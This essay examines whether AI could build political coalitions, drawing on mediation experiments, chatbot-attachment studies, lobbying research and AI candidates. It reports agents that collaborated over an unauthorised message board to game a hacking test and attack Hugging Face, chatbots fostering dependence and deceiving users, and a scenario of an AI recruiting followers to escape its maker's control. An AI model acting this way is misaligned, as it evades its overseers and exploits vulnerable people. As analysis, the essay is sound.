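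In experiments with 5,734 participants, Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after just reading each other's opinions. This is one of the few results in which AI did better than humans at helping a group agree, and the participants had real disagreements about real policies. The test did favour the machine in one respect, because it had learned what similar participants approve of from a large number of ratings, and few human mediators get that much feedback in a career.

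*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. Those relationships matter in coalitions because people who spend weeks arguing over a text learn who keeps confidences and who gives way under pressure. If AI gives them an excellent text on the first day, they may know less about each other when the first crisis comes.

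Evidence from other researchers is thin. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that people have speculated a lot about such tools but tested them relatively little. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with professional mediators, or with participants who had something to lose. There is also some evidence of a bias that would matter in politics. In a benchmark based on 2,225 records from the European Parliament, ordinary language models tended to favour the dominant party's position when asked to draft a consensus. In the parliament of Red, Blue and Green, such a draft would offend Green, which could go to Blue instead.

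### From agreed wording to a government

Suppose the Habermas Machine writes a statement on childcare that the Red, Blue and Green parties all like. Red and Blue can still form a government without Green, and they still have to decide who gets the finance ministry, whose tax rise pays for the childcare, and what happens if Blue's members vote against it. Participants in the experiments could endorse a statement without giving anything up, and no rival was offering them a better deal. The machine was also designed to satisfy everyone, while a coalition builder often has to decide whom to disappoint.

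Good wording still matters, because coalition agreements are long and parties can spend weeks on them. A skilled drafter can find a sentence that lets both leaders claim victory. But the sentence may work only because it is vague, and then the argument resumes when a minister has to write the law.

In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated something closer to real coalition talks. They trained AI agents to speak for the three parties that formed the Flemish government after the 2019 election, and gave each agent access to its party's manifesto. Another agent, based on the largest party's model, acted as the formateur, the person who leads the talks and drafts the agreement. The agents negotiated over 22 policy areas in four rounds.

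The largest party, N-VA, got the most into the agreement in all three simulations. Policies from a manifesto were also more likely to appear in the real 2019 agreement than ones the agents made up. But the setup helped N-VA, because its own model wrote the drafts and the researchers gave the formateur every party's Banzhaf index. When they used an ordinary model as formateur in early tests, it favoured moderate parties despite having the same indices. Most importantly, the researchers chose the three parties beforehand. The agents never had to find a majority or stop a partner from leaving, so the experiment tests drafting a coalition agreement more than building a coalition.

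AI may be more useful for finding the majority. Van Mulders and colleagues describe another system that simulated individual legislators and predicted their recorded votes with 91.8% accuracy. A whip would want such predictions, but coalitions depend on the members who might go either way, and many of the recorded votes were probably easy to predict because most legislators usually vote with their party.

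Van Mulders and colleagues needed the extra training because ordinary chatbots learn to be agreeable and give up their positions too easily. In earlier research they cite, language models that debated each other often adopted the majority's position. A group of AI agents can therefore look good at reaching agreement when its members have only stopped arguing.

### When AI agents cooperate with each other

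In July 2026, a much larger group of AI agents cooperated outside a game. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents run by OpenAI coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

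OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them apart. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 took part in the attack.

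Hundreds of agents can evidently organise themselves around a shared project without a human leader. This is alarming for anyone who relies on keeping agents separate. It is also some evidence that many copies of an AI could work together as one political operation, but it is weak evidence that AI could build a coalition of people.

The agents were all taking the same kind of test and had no obvious reason to compete. An agent that found a trick lost nothing by sharing it, so they had nothing like the twelve ministries to fight over. They also had no voters or rival parties to answer to. An argument that convinces one copy of a model will tend to convince the others, so 700 copies joining a project is closer to one decision than to 700 separate ones. Some of the roughly 500 that stayed out may have refused, but others may never have seen the right message. The agents' records may not reliably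 show their reasons, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

Before Cicero, researchers trained a program to play the version of Diplomacy without messages by having it play against itself. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it was superhuman in two-player games but did badly in games with several humans, because it had never learned what people expect from an ally. Enough self-play can make a chess program almost unbeatable, but in a game that needs allies, a program trained this way may only become very good at cooperating with itself.

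Cooperation among AI copies could still help a human coalition, because a party is worth less to its partners if it can't control its own members. Blue and Green have 55 seats between them, so five rebels in Blue would leave them one vote short of a majority. Green would then be safer allying with Red. If AI agents kept Blue's leaders, researchers and local organisers working from the same plan, they might spot the rebels early and find out what was bothering them. But somebody would still have to persuade the rebels to stay, because they control their own votes.

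## Loyalty: attachment to chatbots and what it can command

A party leader has fewer rebels to win back if party members are loyal. Loyalty means being willing to make sacrifices for someone even when you no longer benefit from doing so. People have clearly grown fond of chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew a popular model in 2025, its users campaigned to get it back, and they kept it for another six months. It is much less clear that many of them would have given up anything important for it.

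### What loyalty is and how leaders earn it

Liking, dependence and habit can all look like loyalty while things are going well. Suppose a party leader loses an election badly, and a rival offers jobs to her four closest supporters. The first still likes her but takes the job anyway. The second depended on her for his salary, and leaves once someone else will pay it. The third has backed her for years out of habit, and stops when the offer makes him think about it. Only the fourth is loyal, and he turns the job down and helps her fight the next election.

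The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Loyal people are more likely to stay and argue. But people also stay and argue when they have nowhere else to go, so a protest doesn't prove loyalty.

Leaders earn loyalty in several ways, most of them slow. They share risks, like a union organiser who goes on strike with the members and loses the same wages. They protect people, for instance by taking the blame for an aide's mistake. They notice what supporters have done and thank them in public. They also give people a common identity, so that leaving would feel like letting down friends. Rewards also help, and at first they are close to an ordinary bargain, but people whom a leader has treated well for twenty years often stay after the leader has nothing left to offer.

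A chatbot can offer recognition at any hour and useful help for years. Sharing risk is much harder for it, because it has no job, seat or savings to lose.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

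Within hours of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o with a new model, users were posting petitions and protests, many with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The company changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), and brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

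The dispute then moved to how OpenAI ran the model. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it could switch models during an emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The protesters' *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

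The bigger protest therefore achieved less than the earlier one. In August, paying customers had lost their usual model overnight, and the company had good reason to fear they would cancel. By January most people had moved to newer models, and those who remained mattered much less to the business, however strongly they felt.

OpenAI gave only a percentage, but if ChatGPT had 200 million daily users, 0.1% would be 200,000 people. The share was higher among subscribers, since the model had come back only for them. Far fewer people campaigned. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The number of accounts is about 3% of 200,000, although it leaves out anyone who protested elsewhere or without the hashtag.

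Their reasons were mixed. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks; some did both. More than half did not fit any of the study's categories. In Wu's larger collection, 37% of the posts that gave a clear reason mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% mentioned users' rights. These figures are rough because a small language model sorted the posts and Wu had not finished checking its accuracy.

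Some of the anger was about how OpenAI treated its customers. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of other posts. The posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to discuss friendship or grief.

Few protesters discussed leaving. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, and Lai found few accounts of people moving to another service. Many thought their companion could not exist anywhere else, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

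The protests are weak evidence of loyalty. In Hirschman's terms they were voice without exit, which could be a sign of loyalty, but the protesters had no equivalent product to leave for. Most wanted the return of something they enjoyed, much as commuters might campaign to save a railway line without being loyal to the train. Posting a hashtag also takes little effort. Stronger evidence would be people giving up money or friends for GPT-4o with nothing to gain themselves. Wu found that 12% of the posts with specific demands raised questions of rights and welfare, but this category mixes concern for AI with concern for its users.

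### Did GPT-4o set out to win this support?

A politician's following is evidence of political skill because the politician worked to build it. Lai and Wu studied public posts rather than private conversations with GPT-4o, so their results can't show whether the model ever encouraged anyone to defend it.

Post-training is a simpler explanation, since it partly rewards replies that people like, and people tend to like warmth and agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. A model trained this way can win affection without planning to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional sensitivity can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem.

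*Persona Parasitology*, an essay on LessWrong, separates what a chatbot's character intends from what makes that character spread. A character that sincerely wants peaceful coexistence could still be part of a pattern that exploits people, because the versions that spread are the ones people become attached to. If GPT-4o's support grew this way, the model may not have set out to win a following, and its popularity would be weak evidence about whether an AI could build one for a purpose.

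### Trials of attachment

Developers can deliberately make people more attached to a chatbot. The best evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They adjusted the internal workings of a Meta Llama model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

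| Measure (0–100 scale) | Lead of the warm versions over the cold ones (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | 11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | 4 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 |

The warm versions soon lost much of their appeal, but people became sadder about parting from them. Sadness rose in every group, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Similarly, attachment to GPT-4o became most visible when the company took the model away and users protested. The study's participants also felt less understood as the month went on, and four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

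Moderately warm versions of the AI produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. Politicians work hard to remember names, so it is surprising that letting the AI remember earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

Other studies suggest that attachment depends on the person as well as the chatbot. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who initially trusted the chatbot or felt drawn to it became more emotionally dependent. The type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke also had an effect. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), attachment grew more among active users than in a baseline group, but people did not report becoming significantly more dependent overall.

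People can also depend on a chatbot without feeling much affection for it. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. That person might happily give up the chatbot for a good friend.

The effects in these trials are mostly on how people felt, and feeling sad when a chat ends shows much less attachment than turning down a job out of loyalty would. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also had no group that talked to a human, so it doesn't show whether AI wins more attachment than a skilled person would. A charismatic organiser who talked to someone for ten minutes every weekday for a month might do considerably better.

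### Letting Claude decide

People can also let a leader decide for them what is true or right. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model rated the conversations and summarised the patterns. Anthropic gives these rates for the most severe cases.

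| What the conversation showed | Severe cases | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A highly vulnerable user | 1 in 300 | 3,300 |
| Intense attachment to Claude | 1 in 1,200 | 830 |
| Claude confirming delusions or inventing facts | 1 in 1,300 | 770 |
| A user handing over moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 480 |
| A user unable to get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 | 400 |
| A user treating Claude as a supreme authority | 1 in 3,900 | 260 |
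| A user handing over many decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 | 170 |

Milder forms were much more common. The researchers looked for distortion in beliefs, values and actions, and found a mild form of each in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. These are rates for conversations, not people, so one very dependent user could account for many of the cases.

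Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, which sounds like devotion. But some of this was role-play, and the automatic ratings also flagged conversations in which the user was the master and Claude the servant.

Anthropic stresses that Claude was not pushing these users. They asked what to do and usually accepted the answer. Signs that someone had acted on Claude's output were more common when the user was attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is the strongest evidence here that attachment can affect behaviour, though people in a crisis may be more likely both to become attached and to act rashly.

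Users' actions mostly concerned their own lives, such as sending partners messages that Claude had drafted or ending relationships. None of these actions was a sacrifice for Claude, and some people immediately regretted what they had done and blamed Claude. Users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs up to conversations in which they risked giving up their judgement. But approval fell below the usual level when they appeared to have acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts, whereas loyal followers would have been more forgiving. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept approving, but they may not have found out that the beliefs were false.

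### People who worked for a chatbot

A few users did much more than post a hashtag. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand and found a pattern that took off in April 2025, nearly always with GPT-4o. Users came to believe they had awakened a conscious being in the chatbot. They posted long statements it had written about itself, and their earlier interests gradually disappeared from their accounts.

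Many then took on a project for it. Some spread prompts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Others saved files that would let the character continue on another company's model, built websites and forums for it, or campaigned for AI rights. The characters had a quasi-religious obsession with spirals, which gave the movement the name Spiralism.

These people come closest to showing loyalty to an AI. They gave it a lot of time and kept going when moderators removed their posts. They also got some of what human leaders provide, including praise, a shared identity and titles such as "Flamebearer".

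The cases are poorly documented, however. Lopez relies mainly on what users posted, gives examples instead of counts, and withholds details that might expose people to hostility. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that about 30% of cases led to a project. Any such figure depends on which accounts somebody happened to find, and people promoting a project are the easiest to find. Gizmodo's coverage of the movement drew on Lopez's work, so it adds little independent confirmation.

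Many of the people involved seem to have been vulnerable. Lopez thought the strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But most cases did not involve psychosis, and some of the people were successful software developers. All of this is based on one person's reading of public posts, with no medical records or interviews to check it against.

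One commenter objected to calling the chatbots parasites, arguing that users who believed they were helping a conscious being in trouble were showing ordinary kindness based on a mistake. Lopez replied that many also acted from an inflated sense of importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Users' commitment was often fragile. They commonly gave it up after the chatbot told them too blatant a lie, and activity fell noticeably in August 2025, when GPT-4o first disappeared.

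### Could a likeable AI lead a following?

Some people who worry about persuasive AI think an AI could gain power through its users' attachment even if very few of them felt it. It would look for its most devoted users, pick those with useful skills and put them to work together. If an AI had 200 million daily users and one in 10,000 was devoted to it, it would have 20,000 followers. If 1% of those were first-rate engineers, lawyers or organisers, it would have 200 of them. These proportions are only illustrative, but they show why a low rate of attachment isn't reassuring on its own.

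The AI would not need to be a mastermind to organize people who trust it. Capable strangers often fail to work together because they don't trust each other or can't agree who should do what. If five people with different skills all trust the same AI, it can introduce them, vouch for them and divide up the work. They might improve its software, discredit its critics or win over a politician who dislikes computers. Unlike an AI's front men, they would not need to hold office or lead anything.

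Proponents admit that the most useful recruits, such as engineers and security specialists, may be the hardest to win. They seem less likely to become attached to chatbots, perhaps because they know how the models work. This is only an impression, and the software developers in Lopez's survey are a reason to doubt that technical knowledge fully protects people.

Critics reply that people become attached to a product, and its maker can change it. OpenAI did this to GPT-4o, first by switching models during emotional conversations and then by retiring it. An employer can sack a human leader but can't rewrite her personality overnight. Defenders answer that users noticed the changes and fought them, and won in August 2025. An AI could also escape its maker's control if followers ran it on their own computers. Some Spiralists had already prepared to move to other models, but people who thought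 that Rui could exist only in GPT-4o would be harder to persuade to switch.

A maker might also try to use the attachment for its own ends, like the ambitious chief executive in Kastner's scenario. The GPT-4o case suggests this would be hard to do openly. Users' affection for the model did not carry over to OpenAI, and many came to trust the company less.

Another objection is that followers are scattered. The accounts in Wu's collection posted in 38 languages. Even if all 6,270 had belonged to Americans, there would have been only about 14 for each of the 435 congressional districts. A union branch can fill a hall with people who know each other and notice who stays away, which helps keep members loyal. Five people writing software or running an online campaign don't need to live in the same town, as defenders point out, but AI agents may soon be able to do much of that work themselves.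 An AI would need human followers most for what only people can do, such as voting, turning up and vouching for it to their friends, and many of these depend on where people live.

The most serious objection is that an AI shares no danger with its followers. It loses no wages if it urges them to strike, and it won't go to prison if it urges them to break the law. Defenders point out that generals and party leaders often keep people's loyalty from a safe distance. But followers know that many of those leaders took risks earlier in their careers.

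Followers may also believe that the AI is in danger. GPT-4o's users had watched it write its own eulogy, and in November 2025 an OpenAI employee posted on X that he hoped it would die soon. People can be fiercely loyal to someone they are trying to protect. But that loyalty gives them a reason to save the AI, not to do whatever else it asks. A person who spends months campaigning to save a companion might not give up one evening for a tax bill that the companion supports. Human leaders often redirect loyalty to other causes, so people who joined a party over one issue end up knocking on doors for another. Nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot's admirers would do the same.

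## Relationships, access and standing in legislatures

A chatbot would not have a vote in a legislature, however many followers it had. Some sceptics think an AI operator would get stuck there because legislative deals depend on who a person is and whom they know, so a newcomer with the perfect amendment may never get a meeting to propose it. Economists' research on human lobbyists, which separates the value of their connections from the value of their skill, supports part of this view, but it also shows that people with money can hire the connections.

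### When a lobbyist's senator leaves office

Well-connected lobbyists may also be cleverer than others, so their higher fees don't prove that connections matter. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates connections from ability by studying former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. When the senator a lobbyist once worked for retires or loses an election, the lobbyist loses that connection in the Senate but keeps the same legal knowledge and skill in argument.

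The researchers used lobbying firms' reports from 1998 to 2008. They compared lobbyists whose former employers left Congress with those whose former employers stayed, and allowed for changes in each party's fortunes. Losing a senator cut the revenue a lobbyist generated by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the median former staffer. This figure includes the full value of contracts shared with colleagues, so it isn't the lobbyist's salary. Revenue fell within six months of the senator's departure, and three years later it was still about 20% lower.

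The loss depended on how powerful the politician had been. It was 36% for lobbyists whose senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for those whose senator had sat on the Appropriations Committee. Lobbyists whose former employers sat on none of the main budget committees had no detectable loss. Clients seem to have been paying for access to politicians who could help them.

This is discouraging but not hopeless for a skilled newcomer without connections. Lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue after the senator they had worked for left office, although some of that probably came through other friends in Congress. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also report that lobbyists who had never worked for the federal government each brought in about $170,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 for former congressional staff, after dividing revenue from shared contracts among the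 lobbyists involved. People without government experience can evidently make a living as lobbyists. Connections needn't explain the whole gap, since the two groups may also differ in ability.

### Contacts and expertise

Lobbyists often say that clients pay them for what they know. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tested this claim with records of about 37,000 American lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of subjects.

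Clients paid 8% to 10% more when the lobbying team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more when it included a relevant specialist. On an average bill of $63,200 for one reporting period, a connection was worth roughly $5,100 to $6,300 and a specialist $1,900 to $3,200. Lobbyists also tended to follow the politicians they were connected to. If a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists became more likely to take up defence, which would be surprising if they were selling knowledge of health policy.

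When a subject became busy in Congress, its specialists didn't earn more, because other lobbyists started working on it too. Expertise was therefore fairly easy to replace even before language models. It would also be an AI lobbyist's greatest strength, though it already pays less than connections do. An AI that can explain any clause of any bill would make expertise cheaper still, and connections would then account for more of what clients pay for.

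Bertrand and colleagues found that politicians deal mostly with lobbyists from their own party but make more exceptions for experts. Among the non-specialists connected to a typical politician, 17% came from the other party, compared with about 26% of the specialists. Politicians have good reason to consult experts from both sides, since neither can exaggerate much without the other pointing it out. An AI whose information was reliably good might therefore get a hearing from legislators who disliked its principal. But such access is limited. Specialists from the other party made up under 8% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59%.

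Both studies measure what clients were willing to pay. Neither shows that the connected lobbyists changed any laws, and clients may pay too much for a famous name.

### Getting a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a field experiment that tested access more directly. In 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action emailed 191 members of the US House, asking each office to meet about a dozen local people who wanted to ban a chemical. All of these people had donated to political campaigns, but the researchers randomly decided whether the email called them donors or just constituents.

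| Most senior person who met them | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| More junior staff | 37.8% | 29.7% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The donors were about five times as likely to see the member or the chief of staff. The numbers are small (eight offices against three), but chance would rarely produce such a gap. The two emails made the same case for the same bill, so the difference came from a few words about who the visitors were. It isn't clear that better access achieved anything, because only nine members signed up to the bill during the experiment. They did so at the same rate in both groups, but nine is too few to show an effect either way.

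An AI with no principal would do worse than the constituents, who could at least vote for or against the member. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* explains that members have little time and favour people who can offer electoral support or useful information about policy. An AI could offer plenty of information, but it could offer electoral support only through people willing to give money or votes.

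Donors don't always get special treatment. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that officials favoured donors. The two results are compatible, because a city has a legal duty to answer a records request, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet. Standing probably matters most when officials have such a choice, as they do in nearly all political bargaining.

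### A bill from first draft to final vote

Suppose a group of rural clinics wants Congress to pay for new ambulances. AI can already help with almost every document their bill will need, but at several points a particular person can stop the bill.

A language model can draft a bill in minutes, but in the US a member of Congress still has to introduce it, however good the draft is. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after the vote, so the case doesn't show how they would have treated a proposal they knew a chatbot had written. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to help write and revise its laws. That September the Speaker of the US House announced that House staff would get Microsoft's AI assistant,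 Copilot.

Next, the clinics have to show that voters care. AI can write voters' letters to legislators, whose offices can use it to sort the letters and draft replies. According to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, experiments by Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch suggest that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal. In 2025 the British MP Mark Sewards launched a chatbot that answers constituents in an imitation of his voice. The chatbot can explain his position on ambulances, but Sewards still decides what that position is.

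The bill then goes to a committee, where the chair decides whether it gets a hearing. The House already has software that compares versions of a bill and shows how each would change existing law. Companies such as FiscalNote and Quorum sell lobbyists AI tools that track and summarise bills, so the clinics would soon know if somebody had cut their funding. Getting it restored would be harder, because that can depend on having something to offer the chair. Lyndon Johnson could offer a chair a better committee seat, but only because he was party leader.

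Software can also write amendments in enormous numbers. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used a computer program to produce about 82 million in an attempt to block a constitutional reform. The Senate's president ruled most of them out because nobody could examine so many, and the reform went ahead. Calderoli's program was far cruder than a modern language model, but better amendments would have met the same obstacle, because the people who control a legislature's timetable can refuse to consider them.

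Before a vote, whips count their supporters. Programs that predict votes can help, but they help least with members who are undecided or won't say how they'll vote. Those members may tell a whip what they want, because the whip's office can help them get it and will remember if they lie, but they have less reason to tell a program.

In debates, members have long read out words that other people wrote. Bertrand and colleagues cite a newspaper report that lobbyists for one biotechnology company wrote all or part of more than a dozen members' statements in the 2009 House debate on health care reform. Chatbots now write some speeches too. In 2025 the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that colleagues were reading out speeches by ChatGPT, which he recognised by the Americanism "I rise to speak". Writing a speech doesn't give a lobbyist or a chatbot a vote, so the clinics still need the votes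 of a majority of members.

AI could still greatly improve the clinics' chances without being able to overrule anybody. Suppose the bill must get past a sponsor, a committee chair, a party leader and a final vote, with an even chance each time. It has about a 6% chance of becoming law. If better drafts, letters and briefings raise each chance to 60%, the bill's overall chance more than doubles, to about 13%. But if the chair is a firm opponent who can't be bypassed, the bill will fail even if the other three chances improve.

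### AI-written letters to legislators

The best-known test of AI on real legislators used GPT-3, a now very old predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had students write letters from both the left and the right on six subjects, including gun control, taxes and policing, and then had GPT-3 write similar letters using the students' work as examples. In total they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, who didn't know it was an experiment.

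Kreps and Kriner counted replies, assuming that a busy office wouldn't answer an email that looked machine-written. The reply rate was only about 2 percentage points lower for GPT-3's emails than for the students'. The rates were almost the same on guns and health, but GPT-3 was about 4 points behind on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. Some of its emails contained obvious mistakes. In one, a writer called Rebecca Johnson described herself as a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. A current model would rarely make that mistake.

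The experiment shows that AI could already pass for an ordinary constituent in 2020. It doesn't show that AI could persuade a legislator, because an office can answer a letter and still ignore its request. It also doesn't compare AI with skilled lobbyists, because undergraduates wrote the human letters. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a recent model and measured what legislators did about the bill.

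Letters can still matter without changing any legislator's opinion. In The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, Kreps points to research showing that letters and emails influence which subjects legislators take up. They have this influence partly because writing one takes effort. If a letter takes half an hour, 200 letters on ambulances show that voters have spent about 100 hours on the subject. But somebody with a list of voters' names could have a program write all 200 in a minute, so the letters may not show that any voter spent time on it.

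Officials who know this will pay less attention to letters, including the real ones. In an early example from Brookings, the US telecommunications regulator received 21.7 million public comments on net neutrality in 2017. One student who supported net neutrality had submitted seven million of them with a script, and an organised campaign against it had produced more than eight million. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique. Language models remove that clue by writing every comment differently.

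In June 2025, Southern California's regional air quality board narrowly rejected limits on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the campaign behind the emails had used an AI-powered platform to generate them. The emails may have swayed some board members, but industry groups and local politicians also opposed the limits, so it's hard to tell how much they mattered.

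Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings as letters become less trustworthy. This would put an AI without human allies at a disadvantage, because it can't attend a town meeting as a constituent. The shift would also favour lobbyists whom legislators already know, so easily produced AI letters could make personal connections more valuable.

### Diella and the AI candidates

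Some politicians have tried to solve the problem of standing by giving an AI an official title. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, as a minister. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that Diella began as an assistant on the government's online services portal, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. As a minister, it was supposed to handle public procurement, a field notorious for corruption.

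Rama presents Diella's lack of relationships, usually seen as a weakness in politics, as an advantage. He told the *New York Times*, in an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is difficult. Having no friends may help a minister choose fairly between bids to build a road, but it is a poor qualification for getting a road bill through parliament, where the minister needs to know who is blocking the bill and whom they are related to.

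Opposition members were furious when Diella delivered a speech in parliament, and 39 of them asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the presidential decrees that mentioned Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports the court's view that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. The court decided that the disputed parts of the decrees had no constitutional effect of their own, and that the case did not concern a specific constitutional office-holder. According to Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court also found that the disputed parts created no new ministry.

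Diella therefore kept its title largely because the title carries no legal power. Any decision it appears to make needs a human official's authority, and there is little public evidence that it has decided a tender by itself. Its standing comes from Rama, who once joked that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father".

Diella's owners also face legal problems. Bisha sued because she had agreed to lend her face to the online assistant but not to a minister. Ta Nea reports that a court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let her case continue. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig public tenders. The people who write Diella's instructions and choose its data can still take bribes, even if Diella can't.

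AI candidates for elected office have had even less success. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to let an AI system gather residents' views and guide his votes. He came last with 179 votes. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. The state's top election official objected that only a person could be a candidate, but Miller's own name went on the ballot, and 327 people voted for him. OpenAI cut off VIC's access to its model for breaking its campaigning rules.

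These results are weak evidence about how voters would treat a serious AI candidate, because independents with little money usually do badly. More importantly, each man would have held the office himself and could have ignored the AI the day after the election. Voters had only his promise that he wouldn't. A small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, made a similar arrangement in 2025, when it named an AI as its leader after its founder left and a human assistant to the AI handled the formalities.

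### Borrowed standing

People who expect AI to become a powerful operator reply that it can use somebody else's standing, so it needs no vote or friends of its own. A senator's AI can write to a colleague under the senator's name, and a lobbying firm's AI can prepare a partner who has known the committee chair for twenty years. Evidence on lobbying supports this reply. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues describe a market in which companies routinely gain links to politicians by hiring their former staff. When a senator leaves office, former staff who became lobbyists lose a median of $182,000 a year in revenue, which suggests that a large company can easily afford a Senate connection.

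An AI with aims of its own would find it harder to hire lobbyists than a company does. American lobbying firms must publicly report their clients, and few respectable lobbyists would knowingly work for a rogue AI. The AI would need a person or company to act as the client, and would then depend on them as well as on the lobbyist.

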